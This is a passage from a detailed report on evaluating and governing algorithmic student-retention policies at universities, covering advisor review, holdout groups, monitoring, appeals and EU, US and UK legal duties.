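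Asking each student for consent respects their choice but can weaken the trial. Students close to leaving may be the least likely to respond, so the results would describe students who are more engaged. For low-risk help such as reminders or advising invitations, a university could instead tell all students about the trial and let them opt out. It has a stronger reason to ask for individual consent if the trial involves sensitive new data or could affect students' finances. In either case, an ethics board independent of the project should decide which approach to use.

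Shadow mode needs review too, even though it doesn't change the help students receive. Hospital managers approved a British study, *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, as a service evaluation. The study kept the AI's results from doctors and anonymised the data. But *Transforming sepsis management* warns that shadow mode complicates informed consent, because the system may produce information that could have helped a patient.

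A university that wants to favour students in greater need can use a weighted lottery. Suppose it has 200 coaching places for 100 students in serious difficulty and 300 others. It could give the first group an 80% chance of a place and the second a 40% chance, which would fill 80 and 120 places on average. Analysts would then compare students with and without places within each group, since everyone in a group had the same chance. But only about 20 of the students in serious difficulty would go without coaching, so the estimate for that group would be imprecise.

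## Advisor review, monitoring and withdrawal after launch

A policy that passes its trial still needs checking, because students, staff and records change once the university uses it widely. An advisor can also accept, change or ignore each recommendation before it reaches a student, so the university has deployed the advisor and the policy together, which Zhao calls a "joint human–AI policy". If the university later doubles advisors' caseloads or tells them to stop overriding the software, the trial results may no longer apply, even if the code hasn't changed.

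### How people use algorithmic advice

The share of recommendations that advisors accept is a poor measure of whether their judgement helps. Suppose a policy recommends coaching for 400 students. Coaching would raise retention by 10 percentage points among 240 of them and have no effect on the other 160. In the last three rows of the table, advisors accept 70% of the recommendations.

| Recommendations the advisors reject | Coached students who benefit | Extra students kept |
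|---|---|---|
| None | 240 | 24 |
| 120, all for students who would gain nothing | 240 | 24 |
| 120 at random | 168 | 17 |
| 120, all for students who would benefit | 120 | 12 |

Much of the evidence on overrides comes from American courts, where judges see risk scores for defendants. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews this research. In the first randomised field trial, with 1,891 cases, the court followed the tool's recommendations 70% of the time, but its error rates did not differ significantly from those in cases decided without the tool. *Better Together?* notes that this trial evaluated only one judge.

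Some people override advice much better than others. One study in the review covered 62 judges, a subset of whom outperformed the algorithm. These judges were less likely to release defendants when there were aggravating circumstances. The weaker judges tended to jail people with out-of-state addresses, although an address is a poor predictor of future misconduct. In another study, of sentencing, departures from the tool's advice were associated with longer sentences for Black defendants. The tool's influence also declined over time, so a university can't assume that advisors will keep accepting recommendations at the rate seen in its trial.

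Staff can benefit from an algorithm without doing what its score seems to suggest. The child protection trial in *Better Together?* covered 4,681 children callers had reported as possible victims of abuse or neglect. Teams of about five social workers decided which families to investigate. For a randomly chosen set of families, the teams could look up a score from 1 to 20 for the child's risk of later entering foster care, and they did so in at least 73% of those decisions.

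Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose cases were reviewed by teams with the tool, though these teams investigated no more families overall and no more children with high scores. They seem to have made better choices about whom to investigate, based on information other than the scores. Investigators found injuries in about 11% of the children they visited when teams had the tool, compared with 6% when they did not. Teams with the tool also wrote about family structure and recent changes more often in their notes. The researchers estimate that staff with the tool did better than the algorithm would have done alone, but they could not test this directly because leaving decisions to the algorithm was legally and practically impossible. Measuring how closely the teams followed the scores would not have revealed the tool's benefit.

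At two of the iPASS colleges, advisors had good reason to distrust the software. *Integrating Technology and Advising* (Mayer, Kalamkarian and colleagues, 2019) reports that Montgomery County's tool flagged some students who had high grades, were close to graduating or already held a degree. Staff discovered this only when the students arrived for compulsory meetings, annoyed that the college had blocked their registration. For the second semester, the college dropped the tool's ratings and used students' first-semester results to decide who needed a meeting. At Charlotte, after the software error, advisors relied on grades and conversations with students instead of the risk scores.

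Repeated failures can also make staff less willing to try the next system. Wan (2019), in *Gates Foundation's College Advising Initiative Had Little Impact on Students*, reports that Tallahassee Community College was on its third early-alert system after faculty said they "hated" the previous ones.

### What makes review real

Advisors need enough time to examine each recommendation. In Georgia State's intensive programme, each advisor has about 150 students. If every student gets one recommendation per term and each takes ten minutes to review, an advisor with that caseload needs 25 hours a term. Mayer and colleagues note that some colleges assign 1,200 students to one advisor, who would need 200 hours, or five working weeks, and would probably approve most recommendations unread. A university with such caseloads should limit the policy to fewer students or hire more staff.

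Advisors also need the authority to choose any available action, including no contact, without a supervisor's approval. If a recommendation takes effect automatically after three days, the log will record an absent advisor as having agreed. The university should require an explicit decision from the advisor for anything involving money or registration.

The screen should show the facts behind the recommendation, with their dates, so that an advisor can spot an old grade or a missing transfer credit. It should also show how many similar students have received the recommended help. When that number is very small, the screen should show that there is no recommendation and leave the choice to the advisor.

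For each decision, the university should record the recommendation, the advisor's choice and the reason for any difference. A short menu will cover most reasons, such as wrong data, help already under way, no places available or something the student said in confidence. Advisors should not have to write down the confidential details. The university must save the original recommendations because it may not be able to recreate them later. Schechtman and colleagues could not obtain the risk scores that Georgia State's advisors had seen, so they could not study how advisors responded to them.

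Managers should not reward advisors for agreeing with the policy. Schechtman and colleagues warn that universities that use algorithms to save money, or that press staff to follow them, are unlikely to match Georgia State's results. Rewarding agreement would also make the override log useless, since advisors would stop reporting disagreements.

A university can test its review process with invented students. Suppose 10 of 50 practice recommendations contain an obvious mistake, such as coaching for someone who has already graduated. If advisors approve eight of those ten, the review is missing most of the obvious errors.

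The university could test whether overrides help students by randomly assigning either the advisor's choice or the policy's when the advisor considers both acceptable. With 600 such cases, split evenly, the 95% margin of error on the difference in retention would be about 7 percentage points. Comparing accepted recommendations with rejected ones would be misleading because of confounding.

### How decisions shape later records

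Helping students changes the records used to train the next version of the policy. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) describes this problem for medical risk scores. Doctors treat patients with high scores, so fewer of those patients fall ill, and a new score fitted to the results underestimates their risk.

The same could happen with a dropout score. Suppose 40% of students who work night shifts would leave without help, and coaching all of them cuts this to 20%. A model retrained on the new results, with no record of the coaching, would estimate their risk at 20%. If the university then stopped coaching them because their estimated risk looked low, the share leaving would return to 40%.

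A learned policy leaves a record of the help it assigned, but evaluators can't always use that record to estimate whether the help worked. If the policy assigns coaching to everyone in a group, or to no one, they can't compare coached and uncoached students within that group.

In the next example, coaching would raise retention among evening students from 60% to 70%. Before launch, the university had coached only 20 of them, and by bad luck 11 (55%) stayed. With a true rate of 70%, 11 or fewer would stay about one time in nine. The policy estimates from this result that coaching lowers retention and stops offering it to evening students, 200 of whom enter each year.

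| Records used for training | Coached, and share who stayed | Not coached, and share who stayed | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch | 20 (55%) | 200 (60%) | -5 points |
| After one year | 20 (55%) | 400 (60%) | -5 points |
| After three years | 20 (55%) | 800 (60%) | -5 points |
| After three years, with 20 coaching places a year filled by lottery | 80 (66%) | 740 (60%) | +6 points |

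Without the lottery, the university has nearly four times as many records after three years but knows no more about coaching. Retraining repeats the original mistake, and the larger dataset may make people trust the result more. With the lottery, the expected estimate is positive, and its margin of error is still about 11 points but shrinks each year.

Zhao notes that giving a group fewer resources can make it appear to benefit less, which then seems to justify giving it even fewer.

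Overrides can also bring confounding back into the data. If advisors override the policy mainly to coach students they know are in crisis, coaching will look harmful in the new records, as it did in the old ones. When the university retrains the policy, it should therefore estimate the effects of help from randomly assigned cases wherever it can. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024) describes how Oralytics, a trial of prompts to brush teeth, kept its algorithm's choices partly random so that it could keep learning. A university could likewise randomize some advising invitations, but it should not withdraw grants at random.

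### Measuring the effect with a holdout group

A holdout group is a randomly selected group of students who stay on the university's previous practice after launch. Without one, the university can't tell whether a rise in retention came from the policy or from something else, such as a change in fees. Students for whom the policy recommended no contact can't serve as the comparison, because they weren't selected at random.

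Suppose an intake has 6,000 students, the university holds out 10% of them, and retention is near 75%. The 95% margin of error on the difference between the 600 held out and the other 5,400 is

$$1.96\sqrt{0.75 \times 0.25\left(\frac{1}{600}+\frac{1}{5400}\right)} \approx 0.037$$

or 3.7 percentage points either way. If the policy truly raised retention by 3 points, one intake would show a significant gain only a little more than a third of the time. Four intakes together would show it about 90% of the time. The last column below gives the cost of the holdout if the gain is real.

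| Share held out | Margin, one intake | Margin, four intakes pooled | Students lost per intake if the policy adds 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.0 points | 2.5 points | 9 |
| 10% | 3.7 points | 1.8 points | 18 |
| 20% | 2.7 points | 1.4 points | 36 |
| 50% | 2.2 points | 1.1 points | 90 |

Pooling intakes works only if the policy and the help stay much the same from year to year. As in an adaptive trial, analysts should compare students within each intake, then average the differences. Estimates for small student groups remain imprecise even after pooling. For a group that makes up a tenth of the intake, the margin of error with 10% held out is 11.5 percentage points for one intake and 5.8 for four. The holdout would reveal a very large loss in that group but not a loss of 2 or 3 points.

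Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that withholding a risk score from a few people can be better than giving it to everyone. Only the people in this holdout go without the score, whereas a score that has gone wrong unnoticed affects everyone. They also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that with a well-chosen holdout the total loss grows no faster than the population to the power of two-thirds. A population eight times as large would then have about four times the total loss, so the loss per person falls. Their work concerns updating a risk score, not measuring a policy's effect. But the argument for limiting the damage also applies to holding some students back from a policy that has already passed a trial, even though doing so may seem wrong.

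The argument for keeping a holdout group without the policy is weaker if the policy brings a large, well-established benefit. The university should set an end date for the holdout, or a level of precision at which it will shrink the group, and start a new one after any major change. Measuring the effect on graduation would require students to stay in the group for their whole degree, which is a much bigger sacrifice than staying for one year.

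### What to monitor, and who is responsible

Many failures after launch are likely to be ordinary software faults. *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) describes faults in two live health trials that used reinforcement learning, Oralytics (79 participants) and MiWaves (122 young adults who used cannabis). On the first day of MiWaves, staff removed some fraudulent participants, but nobody passed this on to the algorithm, which then gave some people treatments meant for others. The team fixed the fault within a day. In Oralytics, a timing error sent blank schedules to some participants. Low memory crashed part of the MiWaves system twice.

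Trella and colleagues sort problems by severity. Red problems harm participants' experience or ruin the data, yellow ones stop the algorithm from learning or personalising, and green ones need only a written record. They classed the mix-up between participants as yellow. A similar mix-up at a university could send one student's grant to another, so it should be classed as red there.

They also recommend fallbacks, procedures that take over when something fails. Every morning, Oralytics prepared a 70-day schedule of prompts for each participant's phone, so prompts would continue if the connection broke. According to *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (2024), the trial used this fallback four times and also used the other two it had planned. A university's fallback should be its previous way of choosing students.

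Monitoring must also cover slower changes in how the policy treats students. The thresholds below are examples, and an investigation should begin within a fixed number of days after one is crossed.

| What to monitor | Example threshold | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| Help offered to each student group | A group's share of coaching offers falls 5 points below its share in the trial | Director of institutional research |
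| Overrides by student group and advisor | Over a term, the rate is below 5% or above 40%, or differs by 10 points between groups | Head of advising |
| Data quality | More than 2% of records are missing, late or matched to the wrong student | Registrar |
| Staffing | The typical wait for a meeting exceeds ten working days | Head of student services |
| Complaints and appeals | Any student wrongly loses aid, or staff uphold five complaints in a month | Student ombudsman |
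| Outcomes | Mid-term withdrawals are 2 points higher than in the holdout group | An evaluator who did not build the policy |

Each owner should be a named person with a deputy, because a position can stay vacant for months. A very low override rate is on the list because it may mean that advisors have stopped reading the recommendations.

The thresholds must allow for chance. If advisors override 30% of recommendations overall and a small group receives 60 recommendations in a month, that group's override rate could easily be 12 points higher or lower by chance. With 400 recommendations over a term, the margin falls to about 4.5 points either way. The withdrawal threshold is less prone to false alarms. If 4% of students normally withdraw by mid-term, a harmless policy would cross it less than 1% of the time in an intake of 6,000 with 10% held out. But a policy that raised withdrawals by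 2 points would cross it only about half the time, so the university should not treat the absence of an alarm as proof that the policy is safe.

### When to pause or withdraw the policy

The university should pause the policy immediately if it sends help or messages to the wrong students, cancels anyone's aid, uses outdated records or stops logging its recommendations. It should also pause the policy if advisors can't review recommendations before they take effect. During a pause, staff choose students as they did before launch, and students keep any help the university has already promised them. The person responsible for the affected measure should be able to order a pause without asking the project's managers.

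The university should return to its previous practice if it can't fix a serious fault by a set date, or if a student group's losses exceed the harm limit. It may also be right to do so if the policy fails to show a benefit. Suppose four pooled intakes give an estimated gain of 0.5 points, with an interval from -1.3 to 2.3, and the policy needs to add 1.5 points to justify its cost. This result doesn't establish whether the policy is worth keeping. Unless the university has agreed in advance to withdraw the policy if it hasn't shown its worth by then, it could keep paying for it indefinitely.

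A university can withdraw the policy only if its previous practice still works. If it has dismissed the staff who ran that practice, or deleted the eligibility lists, it cannot return to it. A holdout group also helps, because some advisors have to keep using the old method.

Some changes call for a new trial instead, including a new kind of help, a different reward, expansion to a campus with different students, and removal of advisor review. A large shift in the student population may also require one, since the original result came from different students.

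### Retrained versions

A retrained policy is a new candidate, even if the supplier calls it an update. The university should turn off automatic retraining, give each version a number and record which version produced each recommendation. It can then run the old and new versions on the same students and count how often their recommendations differ.

The number of students whose recommendations differ between two versions of the policy should be broken down by group. If the versions differ for 2% of 6,000 students, all 120 of those students could be in a single programme of 300. A correction that changes almost no recommendations may need only another replay on past records. A version that changes many, or changes them mostly for one group, should go through shadow mode and a randomised comparison.

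That comparison can focus on the students for whom the two versions recommend different actions. If an intake has 600 such students, the university can assign half to each version and estimate the difference with a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. Pooling four intakes would reduce the margin to about 3.5 points. A university that retrains every year will have a new version to test before it can pool four intakes, so it should retrain only when it has a reason, such as a new aid programme or a clear decline in results. The old version should stay available until the new one passes.

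### Telling students, opting out and appealing

In the iPASS trial, the colleges enrolled eligible students automatically, told them by email and let them opt out of having their data collected. Email alone is a weak way to notify students. Mayer and colleagues report that students at Montgomery County did not remember receiving the personal emails their advisors had sent about early alerts.

A university should explain the policy to students at enrolment and again whenever it leads to an offer of help. The message could read: "Our software suggested this meeting because your grades fell in two courses, and an advisor approved it. You can decline, correct our records or ask someone else to look at your case." The message should also name the advisor and avoid labels such as "high risk", which may discourage the student and don't explain what help is available.

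Students should be able to choose separately whether to decline one offer, stop the policy from making recommendations about them, or keep their data out of future training. They should keep access to ordinary advising whatever they choose. Students who leave the policy should return to the previous practice. As in the trial, they should stay in their assigned group for the analysis unless they object.

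Regardless of their legal rights, students need an appeal that can be resolved before the decision takes effect. Someone other than the original advisor should decide it, with access to the full record and the power to change the outcome. If a grant deadline is ten days away and an appeal normally takes three weeks, the university should either decide sooner or reserve the money. It should also lift any registration hold while it considers the appeal. At Montgomery County, students who already had degrees were required to attend a meeting, and a quick appeal could have excused them.

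Students the policy passes over are harder to protect, because they receive no message and may not know there was anything to appeal. Any student should therefore be able to ask for coaching or a grant review without proving the software made a mistake. The university should record these requests by student group. If many evening students ask for coaching that the policy never offers them, the university should check whether the policy is wrongly passing them over.

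## Legal duties and the record needed before approval

Notices, human review and appeals are good practice at any university, but the law requires them only in some cases. The duties depend on the country, what the policy decides, and how much of the decision a person makes. As of early December 2026, the European Union has the most detailed rules. The United States and the United Kingdom rely mainly on civil-rights, student-records and data-protection laws that apply whether or not a university uses AI.

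### When the EU's AI Act covers a retention policy

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists the uses that count. In education, they are deciding who gets into an institution or programme (point 3(a)), evaluating learning outcomes (3(b)), assessing what level of education someone should receive (3(c)), and detecting cheating in tests (3(d)).

The list is exhaustive and does not mention retention, so the classification depends on which kinds of help the policy can choose. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples for each entry. None concerns dropout, but several concern similar uses.

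| What the policy does | Closest example or explanation in the draft | Likely class |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests that an advisor call a student | Learning analytics that track engagement and inform teachers fall outside 3(b) | Not high-risk |
| Recommends a lower-level mathematics course to staff | Tools that recommend a course level to educators fall under 3(c) | High-risk |
| Assigns a student to a compulsory study plan | Placing someone in a "learning pathway" falls under 3(a) | Probably high-risk |
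| Decides who gets a grant | Automated checks of scholarship eligibility fall under 3(a) | Probably high-risk |

Classifying the grant takes the most judgement. The draft's scholarship system assesses a student's income, expenses and family size, whereas a retention policy would favour students the money seems most likely to keep enrolled. But both decide whether a student gets money to study, so a university should plan for the stricter class. The Espírito Santo policy chose aid and mandatory study plans together, and would probably be high-risk as a whole. Splitting such software into a predictor and a grant allocator would not change its classification, because the European Commission treats linked components as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person.

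Providers can exempt a listed system from the high-risk class if it does only a minor task, such as sorting files. They cannot exempt one that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things like their likely behaviour. A retention policy does this. Profiling removes the exemption for listed uses but does not make an unlisted use high-risk. Having an advisor approve each decision does not change the system's class, which depends on its intended purpose.

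The guidelines will not bind the courts, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final word on what the Act means. The consultation on them ran until 23 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page, and the Commission does not appear to have published a final version.

### What the AI Act will require, and when

Universities do not have to meet the high-risk duties yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses. The duties will cover a system already in use by then only if its design later changes significantly. Even without such a change, systems intended for public authorities, which probably include many state universities, must comply by 2 August 2030. A university that ran shadow mode in autumn 2027 and a pilot in spring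 2028 would start the pilot after the duties begin.

According to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview, the Act has prohibited emotion recognition in education institutions since February 2025. The ban has exceptions for medical and safety reasons, but a retention policy could not use webcam images to judge whether students are discouraged.

The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system or markets it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the training data, write technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, and test accuracy. It must then assess its own compliance and register the system. For education systems, no outside body has to check that assessment.

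The European Commission's *Article 26* page summarises the deployer's duties. A university must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, manage the input data, keep logs for at least six months and tell students that the system helps make decisions about them. Public universities, and private ones that provide a public service, must also assess the system's effects on students' fundamental rights before first using it, and can reuse relevant parts of their data-protection assessment.

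A university that trains its own policy is both provider and deployer. A university that buys a system can also become its provider by modifying it substantially or by using it for a high-risk purpose that the vendor did not intend.

The Act also allows a university to test a high-risk policy in real conditions before it meets all the legal requirements, but normally for no more than six months, with one possible extension of six more. Participants must generally give informed consent, and the university must be able to reverse or disregard the policy's outputs. A trial that measures whether students return after a year, or graduate within six years, would take too long, so the university would have to meet all the requirements before starting it.

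The amended Act makes fairness testing easier. It lets deployers as well as providers use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to detect and correct bias when this is strictly necessary and safeguards are in place.

Buyers cannot yet rely much on certificates. A system that meets an official "harmonised standard" is legally presumed to comply with the duties that standard covers. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. Meeting it does not create a presumption that a vendor complies with the duties on training data or accuracy.

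### EU rules on automated decisions

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to every retention policy that uses personal data in the EU, whatever its class under the AI Act. A university must have a legal basis for using the data, explain that use to students and collect no more than it needs. It must also carry out an impact assessment if the risk to students is high, which is likely when software profiles thousands of them.

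Article 22 also restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. The university may make such a decision only if a contract with the student requires it, a law authorises it or the student explicitly consents. Consent is a weak basis here, because a student who needs a grant may not feel free to refuse. If the decision rests on a contract or consent, the student can demand human review, give their side and contest the result.

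An advisor's approval takes a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR only if the advisor actually makes the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. If an advisor with 1,200 students approves nearly every recommendation unread, those decisions might therefore still fall under Article 22.

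### United States

The main legal limits on automated decisions about American students come from civil-rights law and the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), which governs student records. No federal law gives students a general right to human review of these decisions.

Universities that receive federal money may not discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, disability or age. Deliberately treating students differently on these grounds is the clearest violation. Legal protection against neutral rules with unequal effects is weaker. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that individuals cannot sue over such effects under the federal rules on race, and a 2025 executive order told agencies to give these cases low priority. A university should still test for unequal effects, since enforcement priorities can change and the effects harm students regardless.

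Correcting an unequal effect can itself create a legal problem. In 2023 the Supreme Court struck down race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. The case did not concern advising, but setting a different coaching cut-off for each racial group would invite a similar challenge. Changing the kind of help offered, for example by adding evening meetings open to everyone, carries much less legal risk.

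FERPA lets a university share identifiable records with a vendor without each student's consent if the vendor does work that staff would otherwise do, has a legitimate educational interest in the records, and uses them under the university's direct control. The vendor may not pass the records on or use them for its own purposes. Students can inspect their records and ask for corrections. These records probably include stored recommendations about named students, so advisors should assume that students may read the reasons they write.

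Federal law limits the use of data from financial-aid applications mainly to awarding and administering aid. A university should get legal advice before using family income from those forms in an advising model. A learned policy cannot decide who gets a federal Pell Grant, because federal rules set eligibility. It could distribute only money that the university controls.

In July 2025 the Department of Education issued guidance that allows colleges to spend federal grant money on AI, including for advising, if they follow existing law. The department asks for transparency, data protection and a continuing role for educators, but the guidance does not certify any product.

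State laws on AI vary. A Texas law in force since January 2026 bans developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, though unequal results alone do not prove intent. California's rules on automated decisions require compliance from January 2027, but they apply to larger businesses and exclude public and non-profit universities. Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that covers decisions about educational opportunities. Legislators postponed its start to June 2026 and have debated replacing it, so a university there needs legal advice on which version and start date now apply.

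### United Kingdom

British data-protection law resembles the EU's, but since changes took effect in February 2026 it has been more permissive about automated decisions. Software may make a significant decision alone if the university tells the student, lets the student respond, and provides human review and a way to contest the result. Stricter limits remain when the decision uses sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. A decision counts as automated if no person had a "meaningful" part in it, and a routine click of approval does not count as meaningful.

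The Equality Act 2010 forbids universities from applying a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless they can show that the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Universities must also make reasonable adjustments for disabled students. Public authorities in England, Scotland and Wales, including most universities, must consider how their decisions affect equality. Northern Ireland has separate equality laws.

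In 2020 the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached the duty to consider equality because it had not properly checked whether its facial-recognition software was biased. The manufacturer had kept details of the training data secret, but the court did not accept this as an excuse. A university that buys a retention policy should expect a court to treat a vendor's secrecy the same way.

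The main sector guidance is a voluntary code of practice on learning analytics from Jisc, the agency that provides digital services to British universities. Under the code, institutions should name who is responsible, tell students what data they use, check that the analysis is valid, and set out when staff should step in.

### One system in three versions

A single policy can be set up to advise staff, contact students or award money. In the table, "general duties" means the data-protection and equality rules that apply to any use of student records.

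| | Private suggestion to an advisor | Automatic message to a student | Automatic aid decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Suggests calling a student | Offers optional tutoring | Awards or refuses a hardship grant |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Probably not high-risk | Probably not high-risk | Probably high-risk |
| EU data protection | General duties | General duties | General duties and Article 22 |
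| United States | Civil-rights law and FERPA | The same, with messages that disabled students can use | The same, with limits on financial-aid data |
| United Kingdom | General duties | General duties | General duties, with notice, a chance to respond and human review |

The AI Act classifies a system by its purpose, so the aid decision stays high-risk even if a person is involved, and the tutoring offer does not become high-risk when it is sent without a person's approval. Data-protection law considers both the stakes and the degree of automation. The tutoring offer is fully automatic, but a student who ignores it loses little. If an aid officer made a real decision in every case, the special rules on automated decisions would no longer apply to the grants, but the AI Act's duties would still apply.

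A small change can move a system into a stricter category. For example, a message to a student becomes much more serious if the student cannot register until they meet an advisor, as with the compulsory meetings at Montgomery County Community College.

Aid decisions also affect the eligible students who don't receive aid. If a university uses software to select 200 of 1,000 eligible students for grants, it also refuses the other 800. The university should tell all 1,000 about the decision and how to challenge it.

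### What to demand from a vendor

The contract should state an intended purpose that matches the university's planned use of the system. Under the EU's amended AI Act, a customer that puts a vendor's system to a high-risk use becomes its provider, and the vendor must then supply documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The vendor owes none of this if it clearly specified that customers must not turn the system into a high-risk one. A university that bought "engagement analytics" on those terms and then used it to award grants could take on all the provider's duties without the information to meet them.

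A university anywhere should demand the same documents and access before it signs. It also needs the following:

- A dated record of every recommendation, with the inputs, the policy version and the probability of each possible action, in a format the university can export and keep.
- Every evaluation of the system, including those that found no benefit, with the comparison used and the results for each student group.
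- Notice of each proposed update, and the right to refuse it and stay on the tested version.
- A ban on using identifiable student records to build products for other customers.
- Prompt notice of faults, a way to switch the system off at once, and the return of all data when the contract ends.

If a vendor refuses to reveal its code, the university can still test the system by submitting invented student records, changing one detail at a time and checking how the recommendation changes. The university should not buy a system whose vendor refuses both the documents and the tests.

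### The approval record

The approval record has a separate entry for each claim that the university relies on when it decides to use a policy, so that strong evidence for one claim cannot hide weak evidence for another. Each entry gives the supporting evidence, the known gaps, the person responsible and the date when approval of that claim expires.

This invented entry is for the private-suggestion version. The university tested it on students who entered in autumn 2028, in a three-group trial that compared the policy with current practice and a simple rule.

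| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Among full-time first-year students on the main campus, showing advisors the coaching recommendations of policy version 1.3 raises the share who return for a second year, compared with current practice using the same staff hours per student. |
| Supporting evidence | Randomised trial with 3,130 students per group and a plan published in advance. With the policy, 78.4% returned, compared with 75.0% under current practice. The gain was 3.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 5.5). The analysis counted all students in their assigned groups. Advisors accepted 62% of recommendations. The offline forecast, recorded before the trial, was 5 points. |
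| Known gaps | Six-year graduation results will not arrive until 2034. The trial left out part-time students, who stay on current practice. The same advisors served all groups, so students on current practice may have lost some help. Advisors saw recommendations for only a third of their students and may accept fewer when they see them for everyone. The evidence comes from one intake on one campus. |
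| Responsible person | Ruth Adeyemi, head of advising. Deputy: Jonas Weber. Either can pause the policy without asking the project's managers. |
| Expiry date | 30 November 2031, when return figures for the autumn 2030 intake will be available. The approval ends earlier if the university changes the policy version or the kind of help, or removes advisor review. |

The claim specifies the students, the help, the outcome and the comparison, so later results can prove it wrong, which would be nearly impossible if the claim were only that the policy "supports student success."

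Another entry would compare the policy with the simple rule. Suppose 77.2% of students assigned to the rule returned. The policy's advantage would then be 1.2 percentage points, with an interval from -0.9 to 3.3, so the record should mark the claim that the policy beats the rule as "not established". If the rule costs less, the university should use it.

Other entries should cover harm limits for each student group, data quality, security, appeals and legal classification. Their expiry dates will differ. In the EU, for example, the legal classification entry should expire when the Commission publishes its final guidelines, even if the policy has not changed.

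### Who should review the record

Because the AI Act lets providers of education systems assess themselves, a university that wants an independent check has to arrange one. The review panel should include a statistician who did not work on the project, an advisor who would use the policy, a specialist in equality and disability, and at least two students. For aid decisions, the panel also needs a financial-aid officer and a reviewer from outside the university. The data-protection officer should advise the panel but not vote, because they must later check the university's compliance independently.

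The vendor and the project team should answer the panel's questions and leave before it decides. Panel members should disclose any financial ties to the vendor. The panel should report to someone other than the manager whose retention target the policy is meant to meet, and it needs the power to refuse approval or limit approval to certain students.

Reviewers should check the evidence themselves instead of relying on the project team's summary. The statistician can recalculate the main trial result from the original list of assignments. Other reviewers can trace a random sample of recommendations from the source records to the help each student received. If 5% of recommendations contain a fault, tracing 60 gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one faulty recommendation.

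### Why a lawful policy may still not work

None of these laws requires a university to show that a retention policy raises retention. In the earlier coaching example, an algorithm recommended coaching for nobody, which would have lowered retention. The university could have documented that policy, logged its outputs, told students about it and trained advisors to review it, and retention would still have fallen if the advisors followed its recommendations.

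Legal minimums can be too low to reveal such a failure. A university that kept its logs only for the AI Act's six-month minimum could delete an October recommendation in April, half a year before it learned whether the student had returned. The university should keep the logs until the evaluation is complete, remove names where it can, and explain in its data-protection assessment that the evaluation requires the longer period.

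However, evidence that a policy works can help a university comply with the law. Data-protection law often requires a use of personal data to be necessary for its purpose, and British equality law requires a rule that disadvantages a group to be a proportionate way to achieve its aim. A university would struggle to meet either requirement without evidence that the policy helps students.
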